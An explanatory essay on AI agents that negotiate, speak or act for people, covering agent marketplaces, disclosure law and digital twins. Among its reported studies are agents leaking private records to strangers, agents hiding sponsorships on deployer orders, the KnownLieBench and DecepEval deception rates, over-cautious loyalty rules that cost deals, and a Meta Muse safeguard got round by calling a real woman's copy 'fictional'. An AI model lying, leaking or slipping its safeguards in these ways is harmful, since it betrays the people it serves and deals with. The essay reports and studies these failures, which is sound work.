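Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes how 69 of the company's employees let Claude trade their belongings in December 2025. Claude first interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy or sell, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Each had $100 to spend. The agents then advertised, haggled and made deals on the company's chat system without consulting anyone. More than 500 items were listed, and the agents agreed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. The employees then handed over the goods.

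Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In the real one and one other, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead. Comparing results for the same person or item under each model gives a fairly clean measure of the difference between the models.

People represented by Opus made about two more deals each than people represented by Haiku. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12. A lab-grown ruby sold for $65 when Opus was the seller's agent and $35 when Haiku was. The same buyer paid the same seller $65 for a broken bicycle in one market and $38 in another, where a different model represented the seller.

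The people who lost out mostly did not notice. Participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the average was 4.05 for Opus's deals and 4.06 for Haiku's. Anthropic also asked them to rank their results from all four markets without telling them which model had produced each. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku one, a split that chance could easily produce. The deals they were judging were hypothetical, because the real market used only Opus, and they might have examined real losses more closely. But they could also compare four sets of results, which gave them a better chance of noticing a difference than a customer who sees only one agent's results.

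The agents also fell short in ways unrelated to price. One man's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. The purchase matched his tastes, and nobody had told the agent to avoid duplicates, but asking him one question would have prevented it.

The company's second field pilot, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), was more controlled. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and chatted with Claude for about five minutes about their reading. Their agents then traded the books. Each person also ranked ten books, and Anthropic compared these rankings with the agents' rankings. They put 61% of pairs in the same order. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for so short a chat, but guessing would get 50%. Of the 45 possible pairs, the agents got about 27 right, compared with 22 or 23 by guessing. Anthropic concludes that the market fell short mainly because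 the agents knew too little about the people they represented, and that the agents traded well with the information they had.

凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on the Financial Times, adds that agents told to be tough had a slight edge in the book trade. Some of the more cooperative agents knowingly accepted books that ranked lower for the person they represented, so that everyone would get one. Employees swapping books with colleagues may have been glad of that, but someone selling a house would regard such a concession as a betrayal.

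Complete loyalty can also cause problems. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models on everyday tasks in which several simulated users shared something, such as the money for a group food order. In all four settings, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everybody. Some agents overrode other users' requests. Anthropic has reportedly asked law firms how lawyers serve a client while keeping the outcome fair. A mandate could settle this for a particular job, because the principal can say whether she wants the best price or a deal that her neighbour will also be happy with.

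### Pay, reputation and dismissal

Someone who hires a human negotiator can influence the negotiator's conduct by paying a commission for a good result, telling other clients about a bad one, or ending the contract. Cheong and colleagues argue that these measures do not carry over to AI agents, which have no assets, reputation or freedom to lose.

That is part of a wider argument by Cheong and colleagues that AI agents are not ready to be legal agents. The law is designed for one principal and one representative, but an AI agent's actions are shaped by the company that trains the model, the one that hosts it, the one that builds the agent, and the user. The user cannot see most of this. *AI Agents and the Law* raises the same problem with deployers, who may give the agent secret instructions that conflict with the user's. Cheong and colleagues cite a test of 23 models in which most recommended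 sponsored products over cheaper equivalents and hid the sponsorship when the standing instruction required it.

Outsiders can also get an agent to act for them. In another cited case, agents disclosed 124 emails containing sensitive information such as bank details and medical records after someone who was not their owner called the request urgent. In a further incident, an agent recognised that it should consult its owner before obeying a stranger, but obeyed without doing so. These agents gained nothing by complying, so their owners could not have looked for a motive, as an employer can with a bribed negotiator.

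The case is stronger as a claim about current products than as a claim that AI agents *cannot* fulfil a representative's duties. Faithful success in Liu's test ranged from 6% to 75%, and Huang and colleagues cut one model's leakage from 37% to 6% by training. These figures describe a skill that varies between models and can be improved by training. Human representatives may also serve more than one party. An estate agent, for example, may have an employer with sales targets, but the client can ask who is paying the commission, and the law requires an honest answer.

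Rewards change a model during training, and Huang and colleagues used them to teach discretion. Once the model is at work, however, promising it a commission gives it no money it can use. The developer controls the training and may have both buyers and sellers as customers. Dismissal has some effect because a disappointed user can switch to another product, but she may get the same model under a different name. The prospect of being replaced also gives the old agent no reason to try harder.

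The remedies may only need to work on the company behind the agent, which has money and a reputation to protect, much as employers answer for their staff. But reputation depends on customers being able to tell good service from bad. Customers in Project Deal could not, even when they could see four results, and the bicycle seller cannot know about the £70. A company whose agents lose a few dollars on every deal may therefore keep its good reputation. Tests like Liu's could give buyers information that they cannot get from their own dealings, provided that someone other than the vendor runs them.

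### What instructions can do

Because a principal has little leverage over an agent, they have to rely on controlling it in advance, most easily by giving it instructions. In Project Deal, people who asked for aggressive bargaining got no better prices once Anthropic adjusted for their higher asking prices. Project Swap also found that the choice of model affected results more than the instructions did. The agents could, however, follow instructions about style. One employee asked his agent to be a down-on-his-luck cowboy, and it played the part, wiping away tears as it bargained for a folding bicycle.

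Instructions about loyalty have had mixed results. Li and Shi wrote seven rules after studying more than 50 failures. Under one rule, the agent declines without listing what it is hiding, because "I can't share their medical history" reveals that there is a history worth hiding. In single runs, the rules cut the failure rate of one model, Qwen3-32B, from 25% to 12%. But they made the over-cautious models worse and led agents to mistake their own principals for strangers. Labelling each message with its speaker reduced those mistakes from nine to three in 12 test conversations.

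When Liu tried the same rules on another model, Qwen3.5-9B, breaches fell, but the share of negotiations that ended in a deal also fell, from 59% to 26%, and faithful success dropped by seven points. A checklist of fiduciary duties (the duties of someone who must put another's interests first) made no significant difference. Huang and colleagues found that asking models to think about loyalty reduced GPT-5.5's leakage from 19% to 16% but slightly increased Opus 4.8's. Anyone who writes such rules should test them on the model that will use them, and measure how many deals are lost as well as how much information leaks.

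### What code can do

Liu also tested a guard in the harness that blocked binding steps without the required approval. It prevented nearly all unauthorised deals but did not significantly improve faithful success, because the model kept disclosing secrets in its messages, which the guard did not check.

Paliskara and colleagues had more success with a rule about procedure. Agents sometimes placed a group food order without reading messages from the other users' agents. Blocking the order until they had read them fixed more failed orders than running the task again. Code can enforce this rule well because the harness can detect whether an agent has opened a message. It is much harder for a program to detect whether "she'd like this sorted before the weekend" reveals a deadline. A filter could catch "£200" or a passport number, but a stricter one would start to block ordinary sentences, making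 the agent as unhelpful as one that refuses everything.

### What approval can do

Asking the principal before each binding step seems the safest arrangement, and it would have kept the man from ending up with a second snowboard. The harness can make the agent ask, but it can't make the principal consider each request carefully, and Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* acknowledges that users sometimes tune out repeated requests. Anthropic's coding product instead lets the user review and approve a whole plan at the start. A negotiation is harder to plan because the other side's offers are unknown. The "ask me first" band is a reasonable substitute because it settles the easy cases in advance and leaves the principal only the doubtful ones.

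The principal also needs to know what she is approving. In 27% of negotiations in Liu's test, one model asked its principal to approve amounts that the other side had not offered. The rate was at most 7% for the other models. The harness could avoid this by showing her the other side's actual message. Anthropic has reportedly considered a further safeguard, a document signed by the user that confirms the agent's task and the rules it must follow. 凤凰网 attributes this to a person close to the company. Anthropic declined to comment.

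Requiring the seller's approval does not protect her lowest price if the agent reveals it before asking her. Once the agent has told the buyer that she would accept £200, she receives a request to approve £200, and it looks like the best offer available. She can prevent this by not telling the agent her limit. She could instead instruct it to accept £260 or more and ask her about anything less. The agent can still give away the higher figure, as the models in Liu's test did in up to 20% of negotiations. But a buyer who learns it and refuses to go higher will still pay £260, which leaves her with a surplus of 0.60 instead of nothing. The drawback is that the agent will have to ask her about every offer below £260, including those below £200 that it could have rejected itself had it known her limit.

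## What other people are led to believe

The woman selling her bicycle can read her agent's messages afterwards, but the buyer has to decide from those messages alone whom he is dealing with and whether she will stand by them.

### Four beliefs that can be false

Suppose the architect's client mistook the twin on his call for the architect herself. He believed that a human was speaking, that the human was this particular architect, that she endorsed the date, and that the drawings would be ready by 3 March. He was wrong on all four points, but in other cases he could be wrong about only some of them. If an impressionist phoned him, he would be right that the speaker was human but wrong that it was the architect. If the architect typed "3 March is fine" and had her twin read it out, he would be wrong about the speaker but right that she endorsed the date. If she made the promise in person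 after misreading her calendar, he would be wrong only about when the drawings would be ready.

A principal endorses a message if she wrote it, or read and accepted it, before it was sent. Correctly guessing that she would have accepted it does not count as her endorsement, and neither does a mandate to act for her. If she had let the twin accept any date more than a month away, she would have authorised that kind of promise without seeing the specific one made to the client. The client might still be able to hold her to it, but he would be wrong to think she had considered it.

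Bonagiri and colleagues describe similar problems as gaps, using the example of an imagined designer, Maya. Her AI twin agrees to deadlines she would have questioned and softens objections she would have stated directly. A *source gap* exists when recipients cannot tell whether a message came from Maya, from the twin, or from a person using the twin's help, so they may wrongly believe that a human, or Maya in particular, is speaking. An *authorisation gap* exists when the twin acts within a broad permission but does something Maya would not have endorsed in that situation. An *interpretation gap* exists when people take the twin's tone or decision for Maya's own.

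Maya's colleagues believe that she gave her endorsement. That belief is false because of the authorisation gap, and they hold it because of the interpretation gap. If the twin turns "this won't work" into "I have a small concern", they will conclude that Maya doesn't much mind. None of these gaps concerns whether the content is true. Even if a twin announces itself, keeps to its mandate and repeats exactly what its principal told it, the principal may have been lying.

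Knowing the person offers limited protection against the source gap. The American Association for Physician Leadership describes a study at the software company Zapier, in which researchers trained a chatbot on the messages and public statements of the chief executive, Wade Foster. Employees correctly identified the chatbot's answers 59% of the time, which Choudhury (2024) calls somewhat better than chance. The study used models much weaker than today's.

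### The Customers Bank call

On 24 April 2026, Customers Bancorp, the Pennsylvania company that owns Customers Bank, held its quarterly call with analysts and investors. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pa. bank CEO lets AI clone take over investor call, surprising analysts* (2026) describes the call from its transcript. For nearly half an hour, what seemed to be the chief executive, Sam Sidhu, went through the results, including growth in loans and deposits and an apartment development deal that had gone bad. He also spoke at length about his hopes for AI, which he said would cut costs and boost sales.

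Then the real Sidhu came on and told listeners that the remarks had been "delivered by my AI clone, not read by me". He called this "a live demonstration" of how seriously the bank took AI. The bank had signed a multiyear agreement with OpenAI, so the demonstration also served as publicity.

The chief financial officer, Mark McCollom, made a point of saying that his own presentation "was me the whole time". Kelly Motta, an analyst at the investment bank Keefe, Bruyette & Woods, admitted to still recovering from the shock and invited either Sidhu or his AI version to answer. Sidhu himself answered. The analysts then questioned him about deposits, the apartment loan and an apparent slowdown in the bank's payment service.

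For that first half-hour, listeners wrongly believed that a human was speaking and that it was Sidhu. Their belief that he endorsed the words was probably correct, since he called them "prepared remarks" and took questions on them in person. Neither the Inquirer nor Burleigh reports who wrote the remarks or identifies a false figure in them.

Sidhu did make one claim that turned out to be false when, after revealing the clone, he called the demonstration "a first in the history of public-company earnings calls". Moneywise's *Customers Bank CEO used his AI clone* points out that the games company Playstudios had done much the same in May 2023, without telling the US markets regulator in advance. Playstudios also used AI to produce the script, as PLAYSTUDIOS (2023) announced at the time. Whether its chief executive, Andrew Pascal, endorsed the words therefore depended on whether he had read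 the script before the call, which nobody could have told from the voice.

### Disclosure half an hour later

Sidhu's disclosure corrected both mistakes about the speaker, and it came before the Q&A, so analysts could question him directly. That was probably enough for most of them. But anyone who had already hung up would have missed it, and it could not reverse trades made in the meantime. Some analysts may listen for hesitation when a chief executive explains a bad loan. They now knew that the clone's delivery was no evidence of how Sidhu himself would have sounded, but they had to question him to get that evidence.

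The disclosure also gave listeners their first reason to doubt the finance chief's voice. McCollom assured them that he was real, but they heard him over the same line as the clone, and they had just learned that a voice on that line was little proof of a real speaker.

The bank's shares fell 4% that day and recovered on the Monday as the wider market rose. The fall followed an earnings report that included a loan loss, so it cannot show what investors thought of the clone.

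A later disclosure works best if the listener has not yet acted on what he heard and can easily check it. The architect's client might have laughed if she had told him about the twin at the end of the call. By that evening he had booked a builder, so telling him then would have been too late to spare him a bill. Telling people afterwards also does not mean that they consented. Sidhu's listeners had not agreed to be the audience for a demonstration, and Cicero's opponents in Diplomacy had not agreed to play against a concealed machine.

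### Agents that lie for a company

Sidhu's clone read prepared remarks, but an agent that composes its own replies can also mislead people about facts, and may do so to help its principal. The published scores from Liu's tests of negotiating agents did not count lies to the other side, but two benchmarks from the second half of 2026 measure deception directly.

The main difficulty is to distinguish a lie from a mistake. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) describes KnownLieBench, in which a model first answers a neutral question, such as whether a customer is entitled to a refund to her card. The same model then acts as the company's customer service agent. Its private instructions don't mention lying, but they give it a business goal that conflicts with what the company owes the customer. This conversation counts towards the result only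 if the model answered the neutral question correctly. In one illustration, the agent denies a refund by inventing a policy about opened packages.

The benchmark has 112 cases in eight areas, from airline refunds to debt collection. In 64 of them, the customer is in the right. In the others, the company may properly refuse, which tests whether the model and the grader can recognise an honest refusal. Another AI model plays the customer and can look up the policy. A third model grades the conversation and must quote the agent's exact words for a lie to count. In a second version, the agent has explicit instructions to deny what the customer is due and give a false explanation.

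The figures below show how often a selection of the 18 models lied when customers started with little trust in the agent.

| Model | Business goal only | Told to deny the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9% | 88% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 88% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53% | 86% |
| Average of all 18 | 24% | 69% |

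Claude Sonnet 5 hardly ever lied when it was given only the business goal, but when told to lie, it did so in about a third of cases. A customer's protection therefore depends on which model the company chose and what instructions it wrote, and she can see neither. A company could also end up with a lying agent unintentionally. If it compares models by how much each saves on refunds, DeepSeek V4 Pro may look like a good choice.

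The agents lied about as often to trusting customers as to distrustful ones, but trusting customers detected far fewer of the lies. For the 11 models that lied most, distrustful customers detected 72% of the lies told for a business goal alone, and trusting customers detected 32%. A gap in this direction was expected because the trusting customers were programmed to check less, and its size may not hold for real people.

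Managers and workers in a study by Hu and colleagues expected staff to transfer their trust in a manager to the manager's AI clone, which the researchers call "borrowed credibility". One manager thought people would be more open with a clone than with a generic agent because they would be talking to someone they knew. If that is right, people would be least likely to check false statements when they come from the clone of somebody they trust.

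The near-zero scores of the best models are encouraging, but they come from simulated customer service in which a customer is either entitled to something or not. *DecepEval* (2026) has 1,532 tasks across 28 professional scenarios, each with a neutral version and a version that adds pressure, an incentive, an opportunity to deceive or a conflict. Nine leading models deceived more often in the second version, including some that rarely deceived in the neutral one. A model that is honest about refunds may therefore be less honest in another job.

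### The price of admitting to an AI

Telling people when they are dealing with an agent is the obvious safeguard if agents can mislead them, but it may cost the principal money. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) had 2,234 people bargain online in groups of three. In each of ten rounds, at least two players had to agree on how to split 12 points, and two could agree to leave the third with nothing. One randomly chosen round determined each player's bonus.

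Each player saw the other two labelled "Human" or "AI". All the players were human and none knew their own label, so any difference in treatment had to come from the label others saw. In groups with both labels, players labelled "Human" earned an average of £0.879 per round and those labelled "AI" earned £0.725, about 18% less.

The gap was already present in the first proposals. When players shown as human faced one opponent shown as human and one shown as AI, they offered 3.3 points to the "human" and 2.4 to the "AI". Players shown as AI were also included in the final deal less often (83.5% of rounds, against 88.2%), but about 71% of the gap came from receiving less when they were included. They did worse even in deals that all three players accepted.

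Godazgar and colleagues tested whether people are more generous when they know that a human will receive the AI's winnings. They described the AI to some groups as an independent agent and to others as a delegate acting for a person. The gap was £0.160 for the independent agent and £0.148 for the delegate, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The data don't rule out a modest benefit, but they give the bicycle seller little reason to expect that "I'm acting for a real person" will get her a better price.

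This penalty gives principals a reason to hide that they are using AI agents. If disclosure is voluntary, honest users get worse deals than those who keep quiet, and some will probably stop disclosing. A rule requiring everyone to disclose removes that advantage. It may also shrink the penalty, because groups in which every player appeared as AI earned only slightly less than groups in which everyone appeared as human (£0.768 against £0.805). This comparison is less exact because it is between different groups. The players were also Americans in a short game with strangers, and people who deal with a supplier's agent every week may get used to it.

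There is also an unselfish case for hiding the agent. In the negotiation experiment in *Choose Your Agent* (2026), players did not know that some of the others had AI help, and they benefited from the good proposals that an AI delegate made. The researchers warn that disclosure might remove these gains by making people defensive. That would be a real loss, but the defensiveness may be reasonable, because someone who knows that an offer comes from an agent has good reason to ask whether its principal will honour it, even if the offer is generous.

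*Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) found that people learn less about someone's moral character from a message when it is labelled as AI-assisted. For example, a warm letter of condolence is weaker evidence that a friend is warm if an AI may have written it. People can still believe what an agent tells them even if they distrust it. The paper cites experiments in which arguments persuaded people equally well whether they were labelled as written by an AI or by a human, although people rated the AI as a less trustworthy source.

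### What the law requires

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), chatbots and other interactive systems must tell users they are dealing with AI. Deepfakes, meaning images, video or audio that AI has generated or edited, need a label, and AI-generated content needs marks that software can detect. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, summarising the Commission's guidance, explains that the notice must come at the moment of contact, not in the fine print. The requirement also covers agents that act on a user's behalf. The Act makes an exception where the speaker is obviously an AI, but a twin with its subject's voice could hardly rely on it.

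In July, an amending regulation postponed other parts of the Act but left the date for Article 50 unchanged, according to the law firm COBALT. Only developers of systems already on the market before August were given more time, until 2 December, to add the software-readable marks (Faegre Drinker, 2026). That extension, now over, never delayed the deployer's duty to label deepfakes (Morgan Lewis, 2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

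The chatbot notice corrects the belief that a human is speaking, while the deepfake label corrects the belief that a particular person is speaking. The label is required even if nobody meant to deceive. A company that repeated Sidhu's demonstration in the EU today would probably have to label the voice from the start, rather than disclose it half an hour later.

Under Article 50, AI-generated text that informs the public about matters of public interest needs a label unless a human has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. This exception, which Greenberg Traurig describes as narrow, is the closest Article 50 comes to a rule on endorsement. In effect, endorsement replaces the label, so readers may not learn that AI wrote the text but can identify somebody who answers for it. No part of Article 50 requires the content to be true.

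AI disclosure laws in the United States vary by state, and Cooley (2026) reported in June that several states had passed or amended such laws within a few months. Two older laws show how they can differ. California's bot law, in force since 2019, forbids passing off an online bot as human, but only when the aim is to deceive someone about the content of its messages and so win a sale or a vote. Clearly disclosing the bot protects whoever uses it. Utah's law, as amended in 2025, requires a business to disclose its AI when a consumer clearly asks whether she is dealing with one, so it doesn't help a client who never thinks to ask.

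A rule that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, brought into force in 2024 forbids anyone to pose falsely as a business, a government body or one of their officers, or to misrepresent a connection with them or an endorsement by them. It therefore addresses beliefs about who is speaking and who endorses the words. It applies to both human and AI impostors. An agent that falsely claimed to speak for Air India in order to collect card numbers would break the rule. Air India's own AI.g would not, because it really does speak for the airline. Sidhu's clone probably would not either, since the bank had arranged the performance. As issued, the rule does not protect private individuals from impersonation.

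Older laws on fraud, consumer protection and securities cover most questions about whether the content is true, regardless of who or what was speaking. Cooley warns that these laws can apply alongside the new ones, so a company whose AI disclosures differ from what it says on earnings calls may be liable under both.

### Is a label enough?

Supporters of a simple label have a good case. The label is cheap, a regulator can easily check for it, and other laws already deal with lies. It also prompts people to ask questions. A clerk who hears the notice in a Grok Bot call, for example, can ask the customer to confirm anything important. That is probably all the clerk needs for a call about a phone bill.

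The case is weaker when someone has to rely on the agent's words. Suppose the architect's client receives three voice messages over a month, each accepting a date and carrying the same notice that AI generated the voice. The architect wrote the first herself. Her twin drafted the second, and she read and approved it. The twin worked out the third from her old emails, and she has not heard it. The client can reasonably book a builder after either of the first two messages, but he should call her before relying on the third. Because the notice is the same on all three, he can't tell which one to check, and he risks either disregarding dates she really agreed to or booking a builder who ends up idle.

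Bonagiri and colleagues want a message to indicate whether it came from the person, from the twin, or from the person with the twin's help. That would help, but the client also needs to know whether the person has seen the message and, if not, whether the twin has authority to commit her. A useful notice might read, "This is her AI assistant. She has not seen this message, but I may agree dates for her." A notice would have to accompany each statement, because a twin can read out an approved announcement and then answer a question about it with a guess. Workers in the study by Hu and colleagues worried about this because they could not be sure what came from the manager and what came from the agent.

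An agent can give such notices in a negotiation without revealing its limits. It can mark each offer as either final or subject to approval, as human negotiators often do. The bicycle seller doesn't want the buyer to know that her agent can accept £260 without asking her, and the agent can keep that figure to itself.

More seriously, the notice is itself only a claim. A careless principal may approve messages without reading them, and a dishonest company can mark everything as approved. The notice would then support a false belief that the principal had endorsed the message, which could leave the client worse off than having no notice. Detailed notices are therefore worth having only if somebody can check them against a record of what the principal saw and when.

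An accurate notice does not make what the agent says true. A reporter knew they were chatting with the twin of Delphi's Dara Ladjevardian, but the twin still wrongly told them that the chat was private. The distrustful customers in KnownLieBench caught most of the lies because they could look up the company's policy. A shop can give its customers much the same protection by having its agent link to the written rule whenever it refuses a refund.

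## Consent and control for the person who is copied

Labels and links protect the people who deal with a twin, but the person it copies needs a say in what the twin contains and does, and a way to stop it.

### Why consent to data use is not enough

Bonagiri and colleagues argue that consent to the processing of data is not consent to being modelled, simulated or represented by a proxy. For example, the architect's senior draughtsman might have signed a form on his first day letting the firm store and use his work emails. Years later, the firm could use those emails to build a twin of him.

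A model built from thousands of an employee's emails produces claims about him that he never made in any of them, for instance that he gives way when a client raises her voice. The firm can also experiment on the model. Before announcing a pay freeze, it could try three versions of the announcement on the model and send him the one it objected to least. That would put him at a disadvantage even though nobody had spoken in his name. If the model also answers clients, they may hold him to promises it made without his knowledge.

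A simulation can also contradict the person's own account. Bonagiri and colleagues imagine a clinic where Diego, a patient with depression, says that involving his family would be harmful, but the model of him predicts otherwise. A therapist who trusts the model may treat his disagreement as a symptom.

They therefore propose separate permissions for seven kinds of use. The draughtsman might answer them like this:

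| Permission | He might allow | He might refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | Work emails and drawings | Private messages |
| Modelling | How he checks a drawing | His moods and loyalties |
| Simulation | Practice questions for trainees | Rehearsals of his pay review |
| Intervention | Reminders timed to suit his habits | Messages designed to wear him down |
| Acting for him | Drafting replies | Accepting dates |
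| Sharing with others | The engineer on a joint project | A recruitment agency |
| New uses | Improving a drawing checker | Judging him for promotion |

Agreeing to one use would not imply agreeing to the next, and he could change his answers later.

People model each other all the time. An assistant who has worked for her boss for ten years can predict his answers and imitate his emails without asking him for seven permissions. A digital model of him needs stricter control because the firm can copy it, sell it or question it a thousand times overnight, which it can't do with the knowledge in her head. The comparison does suggest that modest uses of the model, such as drafting replies for him to approve, need little paperwork.

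A more serious difficulty is that an employee who wants to keep his job will probably sign whatever consent form he is given. European data-protection authorities have long doubted that employees can freely consent to what an employer asks, and splitting the form into seven parts doesn't make refusal any safer. A union has less to fear from bargaining than an individual employee does. Andrew Bratt, an employment lawyer at Gowling WLG, notes that introducing twins may oblige a unionised employer to notify, consult or bargain with the union.

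### While the employee is in the job

Bratt advises employers to consider the source material first. Managers may see emails and meeting transcripts as company data, but employees may feel differently when the company uses these records to create digital versions of them. Bratt recommends collecting only what a legitimate purpose requires and telling staff how the company will use it.

Bonagiri and colleagues want employees to be able to inspect what their AI twins have learned, correct them, narrow their powers and retire them when they are out of date. Inspecting and correcting a twin is easier if it consists of text files. A draughtsman, for example, can find the line that records his preference for steel and change it. If the firm fine-tuned a model on his emails, there is no such line, and he may have to question the twin and report its mistakes. He should be able to challenge the twin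 by saying "this does not represent me", without having to prove a technical fault.

An employer could reply that staff would edit out their faults. The draughtsman might delete the evidence that he underestimates how long drawings take, which a colleague planning a project needs to know. A reasonable compromise would keep the project records as they are and let him attach a correction to anything the twin infers from them.

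Uncorrected errors can grow. When the twin of Maya, the imagined designer, softens her objections, those messages may go into its training data and reinforce the mistake.

Managers' access to the twin needs separate limits. MPA's *Digital twins are coming. Is HR ready?* raises the possibility that a company could put a candidate's twin through a simulated crisis to help decide on a promotion. Kaelyn Lowmaster of the research firm Gartner had not seen this happen. Anjali Malik, a British employment lawyer, warned that it would come close to automated profiling. It would also be a poor test, because twins are bad at predicting what a particular person would do in a particular case.

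Bratt points out that if a twin works well enough to take over much of an employee's role, the employee may argue that the employer has fundamentally changed the terms of employment.

### When the employee leaves

After an employee resigns or retires, the employer may want to keep the employee's twin running, train it further on the employee's old data, or let it deal with clients as the employee's proxy. Bratt says the law has not yet settled who owns the twin or whether a former employee could object to its use. He advises employers to cover these points in contracts before a dispute arises.

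Companies also disagree about who owns an employee's digital twin. Josh Bersin leans towards the employer, but Richard Skellett, chief analyst at the technology consultancy Bloor Research, says the twin Bloor offers every new employee belongs to the individual. "Your employer's renting you," he told MPA, so an employer could go on renting the digital version after the person leaves. Bloor pays by results rather than hours, so people whose twins earn money for the company earn more themselves. Lowmaster suggests royalties, modelled on the payments American college athletes can receive for their names and likenesses.

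It is hard to assign the whole twin to either the firm or the employee. The draughtsman's twin would contain the firm's drawings and its clients' confidential information, which he couldn't take to a competitor on paper either. But it would also contain his manner and his way of judging a drawing. Employees have traditionally left the documents behind and taken their skill with them, but with a twin, a copy of the skill stays with the firm too.

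The firm could keep the documents and the plain facts, such as a client's dislike of visible pipes, and remove the draughtsman's name, voice and first-person speech unless he agrees to their use and is paid for it. It would lose little, because his successor can use the facts without talking to an imitation of him. His judgement is harder to divide between him and the firm, because a nameless assistant trained on ten years of his corrections could still do part of his job. Laws about likeness would not help him, since the assistant doesn't resemble him. His best chance to ask for payment is before the firm trains the assistant.

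Dismissal makes matters worse, and Bratt does not discuss it. A firm that has dismissed the draughtsman for poor judgement has a weak case for continuing to offer clients that judgement under his name. But he may not want the firm to delete the twin immediately. If he is accused of approving a faulty drawing, the twin's records might show that the twin, not he, approved it. The firm should stop the twin from answering but preserve it until any dispute is over.

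If he dies, he can no longer correct the twin or withdraw his permission. Bonagiri and colleagues leave such cases open, as well as cases where people have lost the capacity to decide. A sensible default would be for the twin to stop unless he had left other instructions. Otherwise his family might have to ask his old employer to switch it off, while his colleagues kept receiving increasingly outdated advice.

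### A twin that covers maternity leave

One Bloor analyst's digital twin covered her maternity leave, and the company hired no temporary replacement. This case is a good test of the framework Bonagiri and colleagues propose, which examines a twin's authority, autonomy, access and control, accountability, and availability.

Authority is what the twin may do on the person's behalf. With low authority it only makes suggestions, with moderate authority it carries out limited tasks such as booking appointments, and with high authority it can spend money or commit the person to decisions. Before going on leave, the analyst could let the twin answer questions about her published research but not promise a client a new report.

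Autonomy is how far the twin acts without being asked. One twin might only answer questions, while another might notice an overdue report and write to the client about it. The combination of autonomy and authority matters most. A highly autonomous twin with little authority can pester people with suggestions, but if it also has a lot of authority, it can make commitments that the analyst learns about months later.

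Access and control covers who may inspect, correct, suspend or retire the twin, and who sees its data and records. Normally the analyst would do much of this herself, but checking the twin every week would mean working during her leave. She could name a colleague to do the checks while keeping the power to suspend the twin herself. Her manager should not be able to read everything in it merely because she is away.

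Accountability covers who answers for harm, who can investigate it and how the people affected can get redress. Malik expects the employer to answer for harm in most cases. The analyst still needs protection from informal blame when she returns, because her name will be on the mistakes.

Availability concerns who can get a useful twin and who can refuse one. Bloor does well on the first point because it offers everybody a twin. Refusing may be harder. If colleagues' twins cover their absences for free, the company will have to pay for a temporary replacement whenever an analyst without a twin takes leave, and a manager may hold that against her.

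The framework has no rule for who keeps what the twin learned while she was away. After six months, the twin may know about clients she has never met. Bonagiri and colleagues reject the idea of owning twins and prefer to give the person rights over them, but somebody still has to decide whether that knowledge goes with her if she resigns. The framework also has no rule for pay. If she suspends the twin halfway through a client's project, her right to stop it conflicts with the client's need for the work. The paper accepts that other people's rights can limit hers, but it does not explain how to weigh the two.

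### Shadow twins

The draughtsman and the analyst at least know that their twins exist. Bonagiri and colleagues use the term *shadow twin* for a model of a person that is built without their knowledge or meaningful consent. Much of the data needed to build one is already in company databases, including purchase histories and workplace monitoring records. An employer could use a shadow twin to forecast whether someone will join a union, and a political campaign could use one to find the argument most likely to persuade a particular voter.

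An ordinary advertising profile might record that a woman is likely to buy running shoes. With a shadow twin, a simulation of her made without her knowledge, the advertiser could test ten messages and send her only the one that worked. Bonagiri and colleagues think a more accurate model may be more dangerous for this reason. Present twins capture only a small part of what distinguishes one person's answers from another's, so a shadow twin made now might be more likely to misjudge her than to manipulate her precisely. Either would harm her, and she can't correct a model she doesn't know exists. Bonagiri and colleagues therefore want people to have a right to know when someone is modelling or simulating them.

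Shadow twins can also be fairly innocent. Uber staff built "Dara AI", a copy of their boss, Dara Khosrowshahi, to rehearse their presentations. It would be a shadow twin if they did not ask him first.

### Meta's Muse and Vanniall

Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, on 8 September 2026. *Meta's Muse AI Agents Sometimes Tagged in Human Contractors* (Pearl, 2026) reports that Muse reached the top of Apple's American download chart and that a trial feature lets it make phone calls for users.

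Fans had told Vanniall, an adult performer in New York, that they practised talking to her with chatbots. Cole (2026) reports in *No One Is Like This*, an investigation for 404 Media, that Vanniall tried this herself on Muse, posing as a fan who wanted to rehearse meeting her at a convention.

Muse agreed to play her. When the "fan" said that the character should never say no to anything, Muse refused. Vanniall then suggested that it look up what she does professionally and let the character consent on that basis. Muse refused again, replying, "Her work boundaries aren't personal consent to this roleplay." But it was willing to create a "fictional" version indistinguishable from her. In the role play that followed, the character accepted and escalated every sexual advance.

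Vanniall chose a convention because a drunken fan had recently grabbed her at one and started to pull her towards the bathrooms, letting go only when she threatened to call security. She wanted to know whether Muse would discourage someone who behaved like that, but it encouraged him.

Muse's second refusal relied on the same distinction as the layers of consent: publishing sexual material does not give others permission to simulate one's consent to sex. Calling the character fictional then removed that protection, although the copy stayed the same. Unlike the space reporter Ulala, this character had nothing to set her apart from the real woman. Disclosure would not have helped, because a fan who uses Muse this way already knows he is talking to software, and the person at risk is the one he is rehearsing to meet.

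The test shows that the safeguard can fail with what Cole calls light prompting, but because only one person steered the conversation, it does not show how often this happens. It also does not show that such rehearsals change how fans behave in person.

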